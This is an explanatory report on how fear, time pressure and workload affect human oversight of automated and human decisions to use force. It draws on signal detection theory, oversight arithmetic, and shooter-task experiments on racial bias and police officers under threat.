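# How fear and time pressure affect human oversight of automated decisions to use force

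## When a human check improves on a machine's decision

Human oversight of automated force means giving a person the power to approve or stop a machine's decision to use a weapon. The machine may be a ship's air-defence system, an armed drone or a program that picks targets out of surveillance data. After it classifies something it has detected as hostile and proposes an attack, a person must confirm or refuse, sometimes within seconds. Militaries and lawmakers rely on this step to catch classification errors, which can kill people who posed no threat. Such errors can occur when sensors fail or when software is used in situations its designers did not foresee.

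Whether the person catches the machine's mistake is an empirical question. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a person's signature on an attack order does not show that oversight was effective. Testing that requires comparing the decisions the person and machine reach together with those the machine would have reached alone.

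*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers often build these systems to make better decisions than the human experts who then oversee them. An overseer who is worse at the task than the machine can still improve the result if they make mistakes on different cases. But they can also easily make it worse, as a simple calculation shows.

### Where the person stands

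With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the operator reportedly makes the final call on whether to attack (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. For example, a ship's gun may fire automatically at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can switch it off. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has a category for operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A **decision-support system** is software that recommends a target or an action and leaves the decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?*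 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help commanders identify targets.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. An overseer who freezes, hesitates or runs out of time causes opposite errors in the two arrangements, because a closed gate prevents the attack and an untouched switch lets it go ahead.

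Decision support formally resembles a gate, since nothing happens without a human decision. Baum and Laux also distinguish between a person who forms a judgment independently of the machine and one who forms it through the machine. A commander who sees only the map that the software drew can refuse a target but has little basis for refusing it. Such a commander lacks independent information, meaning evidence from outside the machine's own inputs and outputs.

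Which arrangement applies depends partly on policy. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its users have reportedly run it with the operator in the loop, according to Just Security. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human to approve each attack beforehand, although officials and commentators often suppose it does. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

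### Two kinds of error and two kinds of cause

A decision about force can go wrong in two ways. A **false alarm** is using force against someone or something that is not a threat. A **miss** is failing to use force against a real threat. A rise in false alarms often does not mean that people have become worse at seeing what is in front of them.

Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s, explains why. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, describe the version used here. Suppose each person an officer meets presents some amount of evidence of threat, expressed as a single number. Armed people present more of it on average, but the bell curves for armed and unarmed people overlap, because some unarmed people look dangerous and some armed people do not. The officer picks a cut-off and shoots whenever the evidence exceeds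 it.

Two separate quantities describe this officer. **Sensitivity**, written d′, is how well the officer tells threats from non-threats, and it equals the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The **response criterion** is how much evidence of threat the officer needs before deciding to shoot. We can recover sensitivity from behaviour alone with the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

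where a hit is a use of force against a real threat, and z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Here are three imaginary officers, each of whom meets 100 armed and 100 unarmed people:

| Officer | Armed people shot (hits) | Unarmed people shot (false alarms) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | 84 | 16 | 2.0 |
| B: same sensitivity, lower criterion | 93 | 31 | 2.0 |
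| C: lower sensitivity, same criterion as A | 69 | 31 | 1.0 |

Officer B shoots almost twice as many unarmed people as officer A, though both are equally good at telling armed people from unarmed ones. B shoots on less evidence, and so also misses fewer real threats. Officer C shoots as many unarmed people as B, but does so because C sees less clearly. A reviewer who saw only the wrongful shootings could not tell B from C, though the two need different remedies. A better view or more time to look would help C more than it would reduce B's readiness to fire on weak evidence.

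Nor is a low criterion always unreasonable. Meyer and Kuchar give the best cut-off as a likelihood ratio, β*, which says how many times likelier the evidence must be to come from a threat than from a non-threat before force is worthwhile:

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss),

where p is the share of encounters that involve a real threat. If one person in ten is armed and the two errors cost the same, the officer should wait for evidence that is nine times likelier to come from an armed person. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the ratio falls to one. People do respond to odds and costs of this sort, but in many experiments they have moved their criterion less than the formula recommends.

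The formula also shows one way danger could affect the decision. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person deciding and the system as a whole have the same stakes. But someone who may die because of a miss has reason to give that miss more weight than an army or a public would. Fear could therefore lower the criterion without changing sensitivity.

### The arithmetic of oversight

The same tools describe the overseer, with one change: the "signal" to detect is now that the machine is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in this way. The overseer's hits give the **catch rate**, c, which is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the overseer corrects. The overseer's false alarms give the **wrongful override rate**, f, which is the share of the machine's right decisions that the overseer overturns. If the machine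 is wrong in a share e of all cases, the net gain in correct decisions, per decision, is

e·c − (1 − e)·f.

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. For 1,000 decisions it works out like this:

| Machine's error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Wrongful override rate (f) | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
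| 10% | 40% | 8% | 40 | 72 | −32 |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | −37 |

The overseer in the top row catches most of the machine's errors and seldom overrides a correct decision, but improves the total by only 15 decisions in 1,000. A somewhat weaker overseer does net harm. The bottom row pairs the same overseer as the top row with a better machine. There are now only 20 errors to catch and 980 correct decisions to overturn by mistake, so the check reduces the number of correct decisions by 37.

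To find the break-even point, set the gain to zero. Then e·c = (1 − e)·f, and dividing both sides by e·f gives

c/f = (1 − e)/e.

To improve on a machine that errs 10% of the time, an overseer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the machine errs 2% of the time, the ratio must be more than 49. The overseer in the top row has a ratio of 12, which is enough at a 10% error rate but far too low at 2%.

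That overseer could respond by interfering less. A catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 5% imply a sensitivity of about 1.9. With the same sensitivity and the best criterion for a machine that errs in 2% of decisions, the overseer would catch about 14% of the errors and overturn about 0.1% of the right decisions. In 1,000 decisions, this means correcting two or three errors and overturning about one right decision. The check would again improve slightly on the machine alone, but only because the overseer would let most errors through to avoid overturning right decisions.

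The same applies when the checker is a machine. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports a test in which an automated verifier could overturn plans that an AI system had chosen by majority vote. The verifier corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones. Restricting it to close votes produced 1,145 correct choices, four more than majority vote alone, but the researchers picked that restriction after seeing the results.

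An overseer might do better by combining the machine's advice with what they can see. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that this could achieve when the aid gives a yes-or-no answer and the person has separate information. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the best joint sensitivity is about 1.3. If the aid has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the best joint sensitivity is about 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. Reaching these maximums requires the person to give the aid's advice exactly the right weight. When the aid is a much better detector than the person, a person who trusts it too little makes the pair do worse than the aid alone, and one who trusts it completely adds nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice against the available evidence, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its right advice because it came from a machine.

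Results fit this gloomy picture fairly well. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. But the person is sometimes the better of the two, and then the combination may still beat the machine alone, which is the test oversight has to pass.

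The calculation so far counts every error equally, which is hard to defend in decisions about force. Most people would say that killing someone who posed no threat is worse than letting one real threat go. Suppose one wrongful killing counts as much as k misses, and the machine proposes force in every case considered, so that e is the share of proposed attacks that are wrong. Each error caught then prevents a wrongful killing, and each wrongful override causes a miss. The gain becomes k·e·c − (1 − e)·f, and the break-even ratio falls to (1 − e)/(k·e). The weaker overseer in the table, who lost 32 decisions at equal weights, improves on the machine once a wrongful killing counts as more than 1.8 misses. The stronger overseer improves on the 2% machine only if a wrongful killing counts as more than about 4.1 misses.

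The weights are reversed when the machine advises holding fire and the person can order an attack anyway. Each error caught prevents a miss, and each wrongful override kills someone who was not a threat. The gain is e·c − k·(1 − e)·f. With k = 5 and the figures from the top row, this comes to 60 − 225 = −165, measured in misses. An overseer who is worth having to stop the machine's attacks is therefore dangerous when allowed to order them, even with the same perception and judgment. In some settings k should be small, for instance when a miss lets a missile sink a ship with its crew. Someone has to choose the value of k, and an overseer under threat may be choosing it without noticing.

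### Fear, time pressure and workload

A person's catch rate and wrongful override rate depend on the conditions in which the person decides. Discussions of "decisions under stress" tend to treat three of these conditions as one.

*Fear*, as used here, is the response to danger to oneself. *Time pressure* is the urgency to decide within a limited period, as Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) define it in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*. *Workload* is the number of decisions and other demands that one person must handle. An officer in a long standoff with an armed man has fear but no deadline. An analyst a thousand miles from the target who has two minutes to approve a strike before a car leaves a road has a deadline but is in no danger. An analyst with several hundred proposed targets to review in a shift may face no danger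 and no single urgent deadline, yet still have very little attention to give each target. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. The figure is usually treated as a measure of efficiency, but each remaining person may also have much more to check.

Deadlines, workload and fear probably impair decisions in different ways. A deadline leaves less time to gather evidence. Many psychologists model a decision as a process in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and Neerincx and colleagues note that this threshold may fall when time is short, which makes decisions faster and less accurate. The threshold governs how long a person looks before giving either answer, whereas the response criterion is a leaning towards one of the answers.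 A heavy workload also leaves less evidence for each decision, even when the person is calm. Fear can change how serious an error seems. Machines and overseers far from the fighting avoid this effect of fear, but distance doesn't protect an overseer from short deadlines or long queues of decisions.

In practice, fear, stress and time pressure occur together. Time pressure can cause a stress response, sometimes before the deadline arrives, and people in danger are usually also in a hurry. If an experiment varies only one of the three, we should therefore be careful about applying its result to the others.

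### Acute stress in the body and in attention

When a person perceives a threat, the sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a slower hormonal pathway, the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis, releases cortisol. Heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rise, cortisol makes more sugar available, and more blood flows to the heart, brain and large muscles. The parasympathetic system, which normally moderates this response, becomes less active. The response depends partly on whether the danger seems to exceed the person's ability to cope with it. *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) reviews this physiology and its effects on police work.

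Perception changes too. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of 157 officers within a few weeks of a shooting, in which 84% reported diminished sound, 79% reported tunnel vision and 74% said they had acted on automatic pilot. The officers were recalling a frightening event, so the percentages deserve some caution, though other surveys have found similar results.

One explanation, from attentional control theory, is that a threat draws attention away from the task and towards itself, leaving less for weighing evidence and controlling action. An officer watching a man's face and moving hand may not notice that the hand holds a phone. In the terms used above, this is a loss of sensitivity, and it can occur alongside a lowered criterion. Someone overseeing a machine may likewise miss a detail that contradicts it, such as an altitude reading or a child at the edge of the picture, because that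 detail is likely to be less alarming than the apparent threat.

Baldwin and colleagues cite studies in which arousal that matched the demands of the situation improved shooting accuracy and decisions about threats, while too much or too little impaired performance. A calm person therefore does not always decide better. Well-rehearsed skills also hold up better under stress than others. This is a problem for oversight, because it is hard to rehearse noticing that a usually reliable machine is wrong this time.

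Findings on stress and decision-making are less consistent than those on physiology. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes or no effect. Several studies had reported that stressed people prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled the evidence and found no such effect. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a single experiment on men in which stress reduced choices with long-term rewards, but it used a different kind of task, where the odds were uncertain. I would not use any of this to predict whether a frightened person shoots too readily, because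 the choices in the last two papers are about rewards, and the stressors in Yang's experiment were cold water and having to sing.

*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stress impairs metacognitive accuracy, the ability to sense whether one's own decisions are right. Stress hormones act on the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that supports this self-monitoring. To override a machine well, a person has to know when their own judgment is more trustworthy than the machine's, and stress seems to make that harder to judge.

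## Split-second shooting decisions in the laboratory and the effect of race

Much of the experimental evidence on hurried decisions to shoot comes from a computer game called the first-person shooter task. Players see photographs of men holding either guns or harmless objects, and have less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" for each. Nobody is in danger, so the game tests the effect of time pressure without fear. Its inventors wanted to know whether a man's race affects the decision. They had in mind Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant whom New York police officers killed in 1999 when he reached into his pocket.

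### The first-person shooter task

For the task in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues photographed ten Black and ten White young men holding a revolver, a pistol, a drinks can, a camera, a mobile phone or a wallet, and pasted the figures into pictures of parks, stations and pavements. Each round starts with one to four empty scenes, which last between half a second and a second each. A man then appears in the last scene, at an unpredictable place and moment. In the original version, the player has 850 milliseconds to press one of the two buttons. Half the men of each race are armed, so race gives no clue to what a man is holding.

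Shooting an armed man earns 10 points, and holding fire at an unarmed man earns 5. Shooting an unarmed man (a false alarm) loses 20 points, failing to shoot an armed man (a miss) loses 40, and answering late loses 10. A miss has the largest penalty because an officer who fails to shoot a real attacker may die. A false alarm leaves the player 25 points worse off than the right answer would, and a miss 50. With half the men armed, the best cut-off, β*, is 25/50, or 0.5, so the best player shoots even when the evidence is almost twice as likely to come from an unarmed man as from an armed one. Some readiness to shoot is therefore sensible in this game, and shooter bias means a difference in how players respond to Black and White targets.

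Researchers look for that difference in three measures:

- **Reaction time:** players are quicker to shoot an armed man if he is Black, and slower to hold fire at an unarmed one.
- **Error rate:** players shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, and miss more armed White men than armed Black men.
- **Response criterion:** players need less evidence before shooting a Black man. The usual measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is zero when a player leans neither way and negative when the player leans towards shooting.

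The first experiment tested 40 students, nearly all of them White. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men, and took 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. The students made few errors, so in a second experiment the researchers cut the time allowed for each decision to 630 milliseconds.

| Error | 850 ms | 630 ms |
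|---|---|---|
| Unarmed Black men shot | 7.3% | 16.5% |
| Unarmed White men shot | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| Armed Black men missed | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Armed White men missed | 3.5% | 12.3% |

When the students had 850 milliseconds to decide, the difference in how often they shot unarmed Black and White men was small enough to be chance. With 630 milliseconds, the averages imply that they could tell guns from phones about equally well for Black and White targets, with a sensitivity of about 2.4 and 2.3 respectively. But they shot Black men on less evidence, with a criterion of about −0.24 for Black targets and 0.01 for White ones.

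Participants could have scored perfectly by looking only at the targets' hands, and afterwards they recognised the faces no better than chance, yet race still affected their decisions. *Police Officer's Dilemma*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes brain recordings in which responses to Black and White targets differed about 230 milliseconds after the target appeared. In later experiments, Correll and colleagues found that the bias varied with participants' perceptions of the cultural stereotype of Black people, but not with their own prejudice. Black and White adults showed the same level of bias. A widely known stereotype explains these results better than personal hostility does.

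### Police officers and civilians

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states at a training seminar, and 127 civilians from the districts where the Denver officers worked. All three groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded, and the size of the bias did not differ reliably between officers and civilians. Among the seminar officers, the bias was larger in those who served bigger cities, or areas with more violent crime or more Black residents.

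The officers did better in other ways. They answered slightly faster and had greater sensitivity, and their average criterion was close to zero, whereas the civilians leaned towards shooting. The evidence that officers were also less biased in their decisions is weaker. The civilians clearly set a lower criterion for Black men (p = 0.02), the Denver officers possibly did (p = 0.07), and the other officers did not. But a direct comparison of the three groups found no significant difference in this bias (p = 0.16).

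The researchers then repeated the comparison with a time limit of 630 milliseconds, 31 new officers and 45 new civilians. The civilians again set a lower criterion for Black men (−0.30, against −0.19 for White men). The officers' criterion was slightly higher for Black men (−0.07, against −0.12 for White men), but the difference was not significant. This time the difference in racial bias between officers and civilians just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). So the well-known conclusion that officers' decisions are unbiased, even though their reaction times are not, depends heavily on a small sample and on failures to find an effect.

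The evidence on haste is much stronger. The table below gives the Denver results for both time limits, with Black and White targets combined. The error rates exclude late answers and are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average sensitivity and criterion.

| Group | Time allowed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
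| Officers | 850 ms | 3.5 | −0.01 | 4% | 4% |
| Civilians | 850 ms | 3.2 | −0.06 | 6% | 5% |
| Officers | 630 ms | 2.3 | −0.10 | 15% | 11% |
| Civilians | 630 ms | 1.4 | −0.24 | 32% | 17% |

Officers shot nearly four times as many unarmed men when they had about a fifth of a second less to decide. Most of the increase came from officers being less able to tell armed men from unarmed men, and a smaller part came from their being more ready to shoot. Officers with the shorter time limit did worse than untrained civilians with the longer one.

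### The size of the bias

Mekawi and Bresin pooled 42 studies in a 2015 meta-analysis, *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* People were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, by 0.11. They also set a lower criterion for shooting Black men, by 0.19, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.37. These effects are all small by the usual conventions. Race made no reliable difference overall to sensitivity, which is how well people distinguished armed from unarmed men, or to the false-alarm rate, which is how often they shot unarmed men. Racial differences in false alarms did appear in studies from American states with permissive gun laws.

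The criterion can differ by race even when false alarms do not, because it combines both kinds of error and also falls when people miss fewer armed men of one race. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in Germany after replacing the Black faces with faces that Germans would take for Arab. In one study, 134 police students and 156 civilians had 850 milliseconds to answer. They missed fewer armed Arab men (6%) than armed White men (10%), but shot 11% of unarmed men in both groups. An online repeat with 191 civilians gave the same pattern.

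In the newest replication, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026), Stelter, Essien and colleagues tested 208 serving German officers and 237 civilians, again giving them 850 milliseconds to respond. Both groups were faster and more accurate with armed Arab men than with armed White men, and again neither showed a reliable difference for unarmed men. The officers were as biased as the civilians, which differs from the Denver researchers' conclusion.

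Results from other police samples are mixed. The two German articles list experiments in which officers' bias disappeared after the early rounds, others in which officers showed no bias, and one in which special-unit officers were more biased than patrol officers. They also list some experiments in more realistic simulators in which officers were biased in favour of Black suspects. *The World Is Not Black and White*, by Sadler, Correll and colleagues, added targets from other ethnic groups and still found that students' and officers' reaction times were biased against Black men.

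In a 2026 study, Stelter and colleagues split each person's rounds into two halves and checked whether people who looked biased in one half also looked biased in the other. The correlation was 0.01 for reaction times, 0.10 for errors and 0.19 for the criterion, so a police force could not use the task to pick out biased officers. Bias scores also followed roughly a bell curve, which the researchers took as a sign that bias was not confined to a few people. But scores that are mostly noise would form a bell curve too, so the shape is weak evidence of how many officers are biased.

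### Does haste cause the bias?

In the 2023 German studies, shooter bias appeared only when the time limit was 850 milliseconds. The first study, with 230 police students and 100 civilians, used a limit of 630 milliseconds and found no bias in reaction times, errors or criterion. These results do not fit the common explanation that people fall back on stereotypes when they have no time to think. If that were so, a shorter time limit should make the bias larger.

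Stelter and colleagues consider several explanations. A very short limit may compress reaction times so much that a 10-millisecond difference disappears, as also happened in Denver. But the bias should then have appeared in the errors, as it did for the American students in 2002, and it did not. The later studies also used only the Arab and White faces that raters had judged most typical of their group, while the first used a more varied set. A programming error in the first study also meant that the mix of armed, unarmed, Arab and White men varied from player to player. Because the time limit, the faces and the mix all changed together, the comparison cannot show which mattered. A proper test of the time limit would randomly assign players to one limit or the other and show them all the same pictures.

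The German results do match the Denver ones on accuracy. Police students had an average sensitivity of 2.1 with a limit of 630 milliseconds and 3.4 with 850, and their criterion was lower under the shorter limit. Mekawi and Bresin found that the time limit affected racial bias in reaction times but not in errors. Time pressure clearly makes people shoot more unarmed men, but there is no good evidence that it widens the racial gap in those errors.

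### How evidence builds up to a decision

The drift diffusion model helps explain how this could be. It is the most widely used model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) applies it to shooting. The model has four parts: the threshold; the starting point, which is any leaning before the man appears; the drift rate, which is how strongly the evidence points one way at each moment; and the time it takes to see the picture and move a finger.

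In a simplified version, a player keeps a running score that starts at 5. The player shoots if the score reaches 10 and holds fire if it falls to 0. Each glance at the man moves the score by one point. When he is unarmed, 60% of glances move it down and 40% misleadingly move it up. When he is armed, the percentages are reversed. The table gives the resulting errors and the effect of changing one part.

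| Player | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed | Average glances at an unarmed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 12% | 19 |
| Starting point: score begins at 6 | 18% | 7% | 21 |
| Drift: 3 more glances in every 100 point towards "shoot" | 20% | 7% | 22 |
| Threshold: each limit only 3 points from the start | 23% | 23% | 8 |

A head start and tilted evidence lead to almost the same errors, and signal detection theory would describe both as a lower response criterion. Reaction times help to tell them apart, because a head start matters most in quick decisions, before later evidence outweighs it, while tilted evidence also affects slow ones. In experiments with students, race has mainly affected the drift rate. The man's race seems to have counted as part of the evidence while the students were working out what he was holding. On average, they did not begin each round more ready to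 shoot if he turned out to be Black.

Time pressure lowers the threshold. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which, as the model predicts, a longer time limit raised people's estimated threshold and blurring the guns lowered the drift rate. In the simplified version, moving the thresholds closer roughly doubles both kinds of error but does not increase the effect of the tilt. The tilt adds 8 percentage points to the false alarm rate when the thresholds are 5 points away and 7 when they are 3 points away. A person in a hurry can therefore shoot far more unarmed men of every race while the gap between races stays about the same.

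### What a warning does

Police officers usually know something about a suspect before they see him. In 2014 an officer in Cleveland responded to a report of a Black male pointing a gun at people and, within seconds of arriving, shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol. Using a newspaper's database of police shootings, Johnson and colleagues estimate that officers had information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases. The information included whether the suspect was armed in 55% of cases and his race in 29%.

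In one experiment, 102 students and 51 officers did a simulated shooting task. For two seconds before each round, they read a message such as "The suspect is an armed Black male". The messages always stated the man's race correctly, and half of them mentioned a weapon. The man was armed in three-quarters of the rounds where the message mentioned a weapon and in a quarter of the rounds where it did not. Participants had 650 milliseconds to respond. Students made errors in 21% of rounds. Officers made errors in 15% but took about 50 milliseconds longer to answer.

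Neither group treated Black and White men differently. Every message in this experiment gave the man's race, so concluding that the messages removed a bias requires a comparison with rounds that had no message. In those rounds, students shot Black men more often, and in the model this bias appeared in the drift rate. When students learned the man's race beforehand, the difference disappeared from both their decisions and their drift rates. Two seconds may have been enough for them to control the stereotype before the object appeared. Officers' decisions showed no racial difference even without a message, although race did affect their starting point.

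The word "armed" made both groups more likely to shoot. People shot 20% of unarmed men when the message wrongly described them as armed, compared with 15% when it did not mention a weapon. They also failed to shoot fewer of the armed men after a correct warning, 16% compared with 22%. It was reasonable to give some weight to a warning that was right three times out of four, but doing so led people to shoot more of the unarmed men it wrongly described. A machine that labels a target as hostile before a person looks at it could have a similar effect.

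### Practice and distraction

The Denver researchers, Correll and colleagues, suspected that training explained the officers' better decisions, so they had 58 students play the game twice on one day and twice again two days later. In the first game of each day, the students set a lower criterion for shooting Black men than white men. In the second game, the difference disappeared and their sensitivity improved. But these gains did not last the two days between sessions, and the bias in reaction times did not change.

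This suggested that practice had not weakened the stereotype and that the students were overriding it with effort. If so, distracting them should bring the bias back. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, tested this on undergraduates at the University of Chicago and analysed results from 122. Some practised for 116 rounds, and the others went almost straight to the test. All then played with a 630-millisecond limit while a recorded voice read out numbers. In the easiest part, they ignored the voice. In the middle part, they said whether each number was above or below five, and in the hardest, whether it was higher or lower than the one before. The table shows how much lower their criterion was for Black men than for White men.

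| Students | Ignoring the numbers | Comparing with five | Comparing with the last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Practice | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Practice removed the bias when students could concentrate, but the bias returned when they were distracted. In the hardest condition, the practised students shot 22% of unarmed Black men and 19% of unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 19% of armed Black men and 26% of armed White men. As in Germany, the larger difference was in failures to shoot armed men. Both groups became worse at telling armed men from unarmed men as soon as they had to respond to the numbers.

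The researchers wrote that "the benefits of practice were completely erased". This is true of the bias, but the practised students remained somewhat more accurate than the others. The two groups ended up with similar bias partly because the unpractised students' bias had, if anything, shrunk. The key result was significant (p = 0.012), but it came from one experiment on students after a few minutes of practice, and police training lasts much longer. Singh told the University of Colorado Boulder, in *Psychologists explore cops' decision to shoot*, that a next step could be to repeat the experiment with officers. If the result holds for them, an overseer who judges well in a quiet training room may judge worse while also answering a radio.

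A more recent paper, *Pulling away from the trigger* (2024), tested a writing exercise meant to make people feel less threatened. Participants wrote about their purpose in life, their personal values or a neutral topic, and then played the game. Those who had written about purpose or values shot fewer unarmed men and were no slower. The result is encouraging for such a simple exercise, but it comes from a single study and gives little evidence of how long the effect would last in someone doing police work.

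### Limits of the task

The men in the pictures do not move, speak or respond to orders, and the player cannot step behind a car or shout a warning. Players also lose points if they wait, whereas one officer told Correll and colleagues that police learn to hold their fire when they are unsure, until they can see more clearly. The task therefore measures how well people decide once they have run out of time, but not what they might have done to gain more time.

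Half the men in the standard game are armed, a far higher proportion than an officer would meet on most streets, and people adjust to the odds. In the dispatch experiment, players made more false alarms and fewer misses when most of the men were armed than when few were. If only one man in ten carried a gun and the points stayed the same, the best cut-off would rise from 0.5 to 4.5, and a sensible player would hold fire much more often. An officer who shoots 15% of unarmed men in the game would therefore not necessarily do so on patrol. Comparisons within the game, such as those between officers and civilians or between short and long time limits, are more trustworthy than the error rates.

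The players were also safe. Students in the original experiment risked nothing worse than losing 40 points and perhaps a $30 prize. Singh and colleagues suggest that fear and exhaustion could undo an officer's training, as counting numbers undid their students' practice, but nobody in their experiment had reason to be afraid.

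## Police officers tested under threat of being hit

Experiments on fear have to frighten people, and research ethics allow few ways to do it. Most researchers have used small amounts of pain from plastic bullets or electric shocks. In the best designs, the same officers do the same task with and without the threat of pain. Everything else stays the same, so the threat is the most likely cause of any difference in their decisions.

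### The shoot-back cannon

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, tested 36 Dutch police officers under threat of being hit. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter summary of the experiment, the officers had served almost 15 years on average. They stood five metres from a life-size video, holding a pistol that fired blanks and carried a laser. Suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects. Some drew a gun and fired, and the officer was supposed to shoot them. Others showed empty hands and surrendered.

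An air cannon pointed at the officer's legs. In the threatening session it fired 15-millimetre plastic bullets while armed suspects were shooting, and it hit each officer five to seven times. In the other session the cannon stayed in place but switched off, and the experimenters told the officers that it would not fire. Each session had 48 suspects, and some officers did the threatening session first while others did it second. With the cannon on, officers reported more anxiety and mental effort, and their hearts beat faster. The summary gives these averages:

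| Measure | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | about 12% | about 18% |
| Time taken to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Time spent looking at an armed suspect (correct shots) | 394 ms | 372 ms |

The threat led officers to shoot about 1.5 times as many people who were surrendering. They also shot armed suspects 26 milliseconds sooner, but less accurately.

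Such a small gain in speed could matter in a gunfight. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a later paper on gaze training, cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds from the suspect's first movement to shoot back. An officer who waits for an attack to begin will therefore often fire second. Firing early protects the officer but endangers people who are only raising their hands.

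### Where the officers were looking

Twenty of the Dutch officers wore eye trackers. The threat made no reliable difference to where they looked before a suspect appeared or how soon their eyes settled on him, so the study found no evidence that the extra wrongful shots happened because fear made officers look in the wrong place. Under threat, they looked at armed suspects for 22 milliseconds less, which would be expected if they were also shooting sooner.

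Officers shot surrendering suspects about 100 milliseconds sooner than they shot armed ones, which suggests a different explanation for the wrongful shots. If recognising a gun and firing takes nearly half a second, an officer who fires in less than 400 milliseconds has probably started to act before making out what is in the suspect's hands. Many officers said that, with the cannon on, they often shot at the first sight of a suspect. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see than on what was there. Li and Cui (2026) use the term "shooting before seeing" for such responses in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies.

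Wrongful shots were about 100 milliseconds faster than correct ones even when the cannon was off. Officers were therefore shooting too early in both sessions, and the threat made them do it more often. In the drift diffusion model, quick errors like these are a sign that the decision starts out closer to "shoot". Some of the gap might arise because a man drawing a gun moves differently from a man raising his hands, but that wouldn't explain what the officers said about their own shots.

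The eye-tracking result is weaker evidence than the timing. An eye tracker records only where someone is looking, and under attentional control theory a frightened person can look straight at a hand without taking in what it holds. Twenty people are also too few to rule out a modest change in gaze. The suspects appeared so suddenly that officers had little time to look anywhere else. In an earlier experiment by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, officers under threat did look more at their opponent's head and weapon.

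### A lower criterion, lower sensitivity or both

We need the hit rate to tell whether the rise in false alarms from 12% to 18% reflects a lower criterion or lower sensitivity. Suppose the officers shot 95% of armed suspects with the cannon off. With 12% false alarms, their sensitivity would be 2.8. If the threat lowered only their criterion, they would shoot 97% of armed suspects with the cannon on. If they still shot 95%, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 2.6. That difference of two armed suspects in every hundred would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

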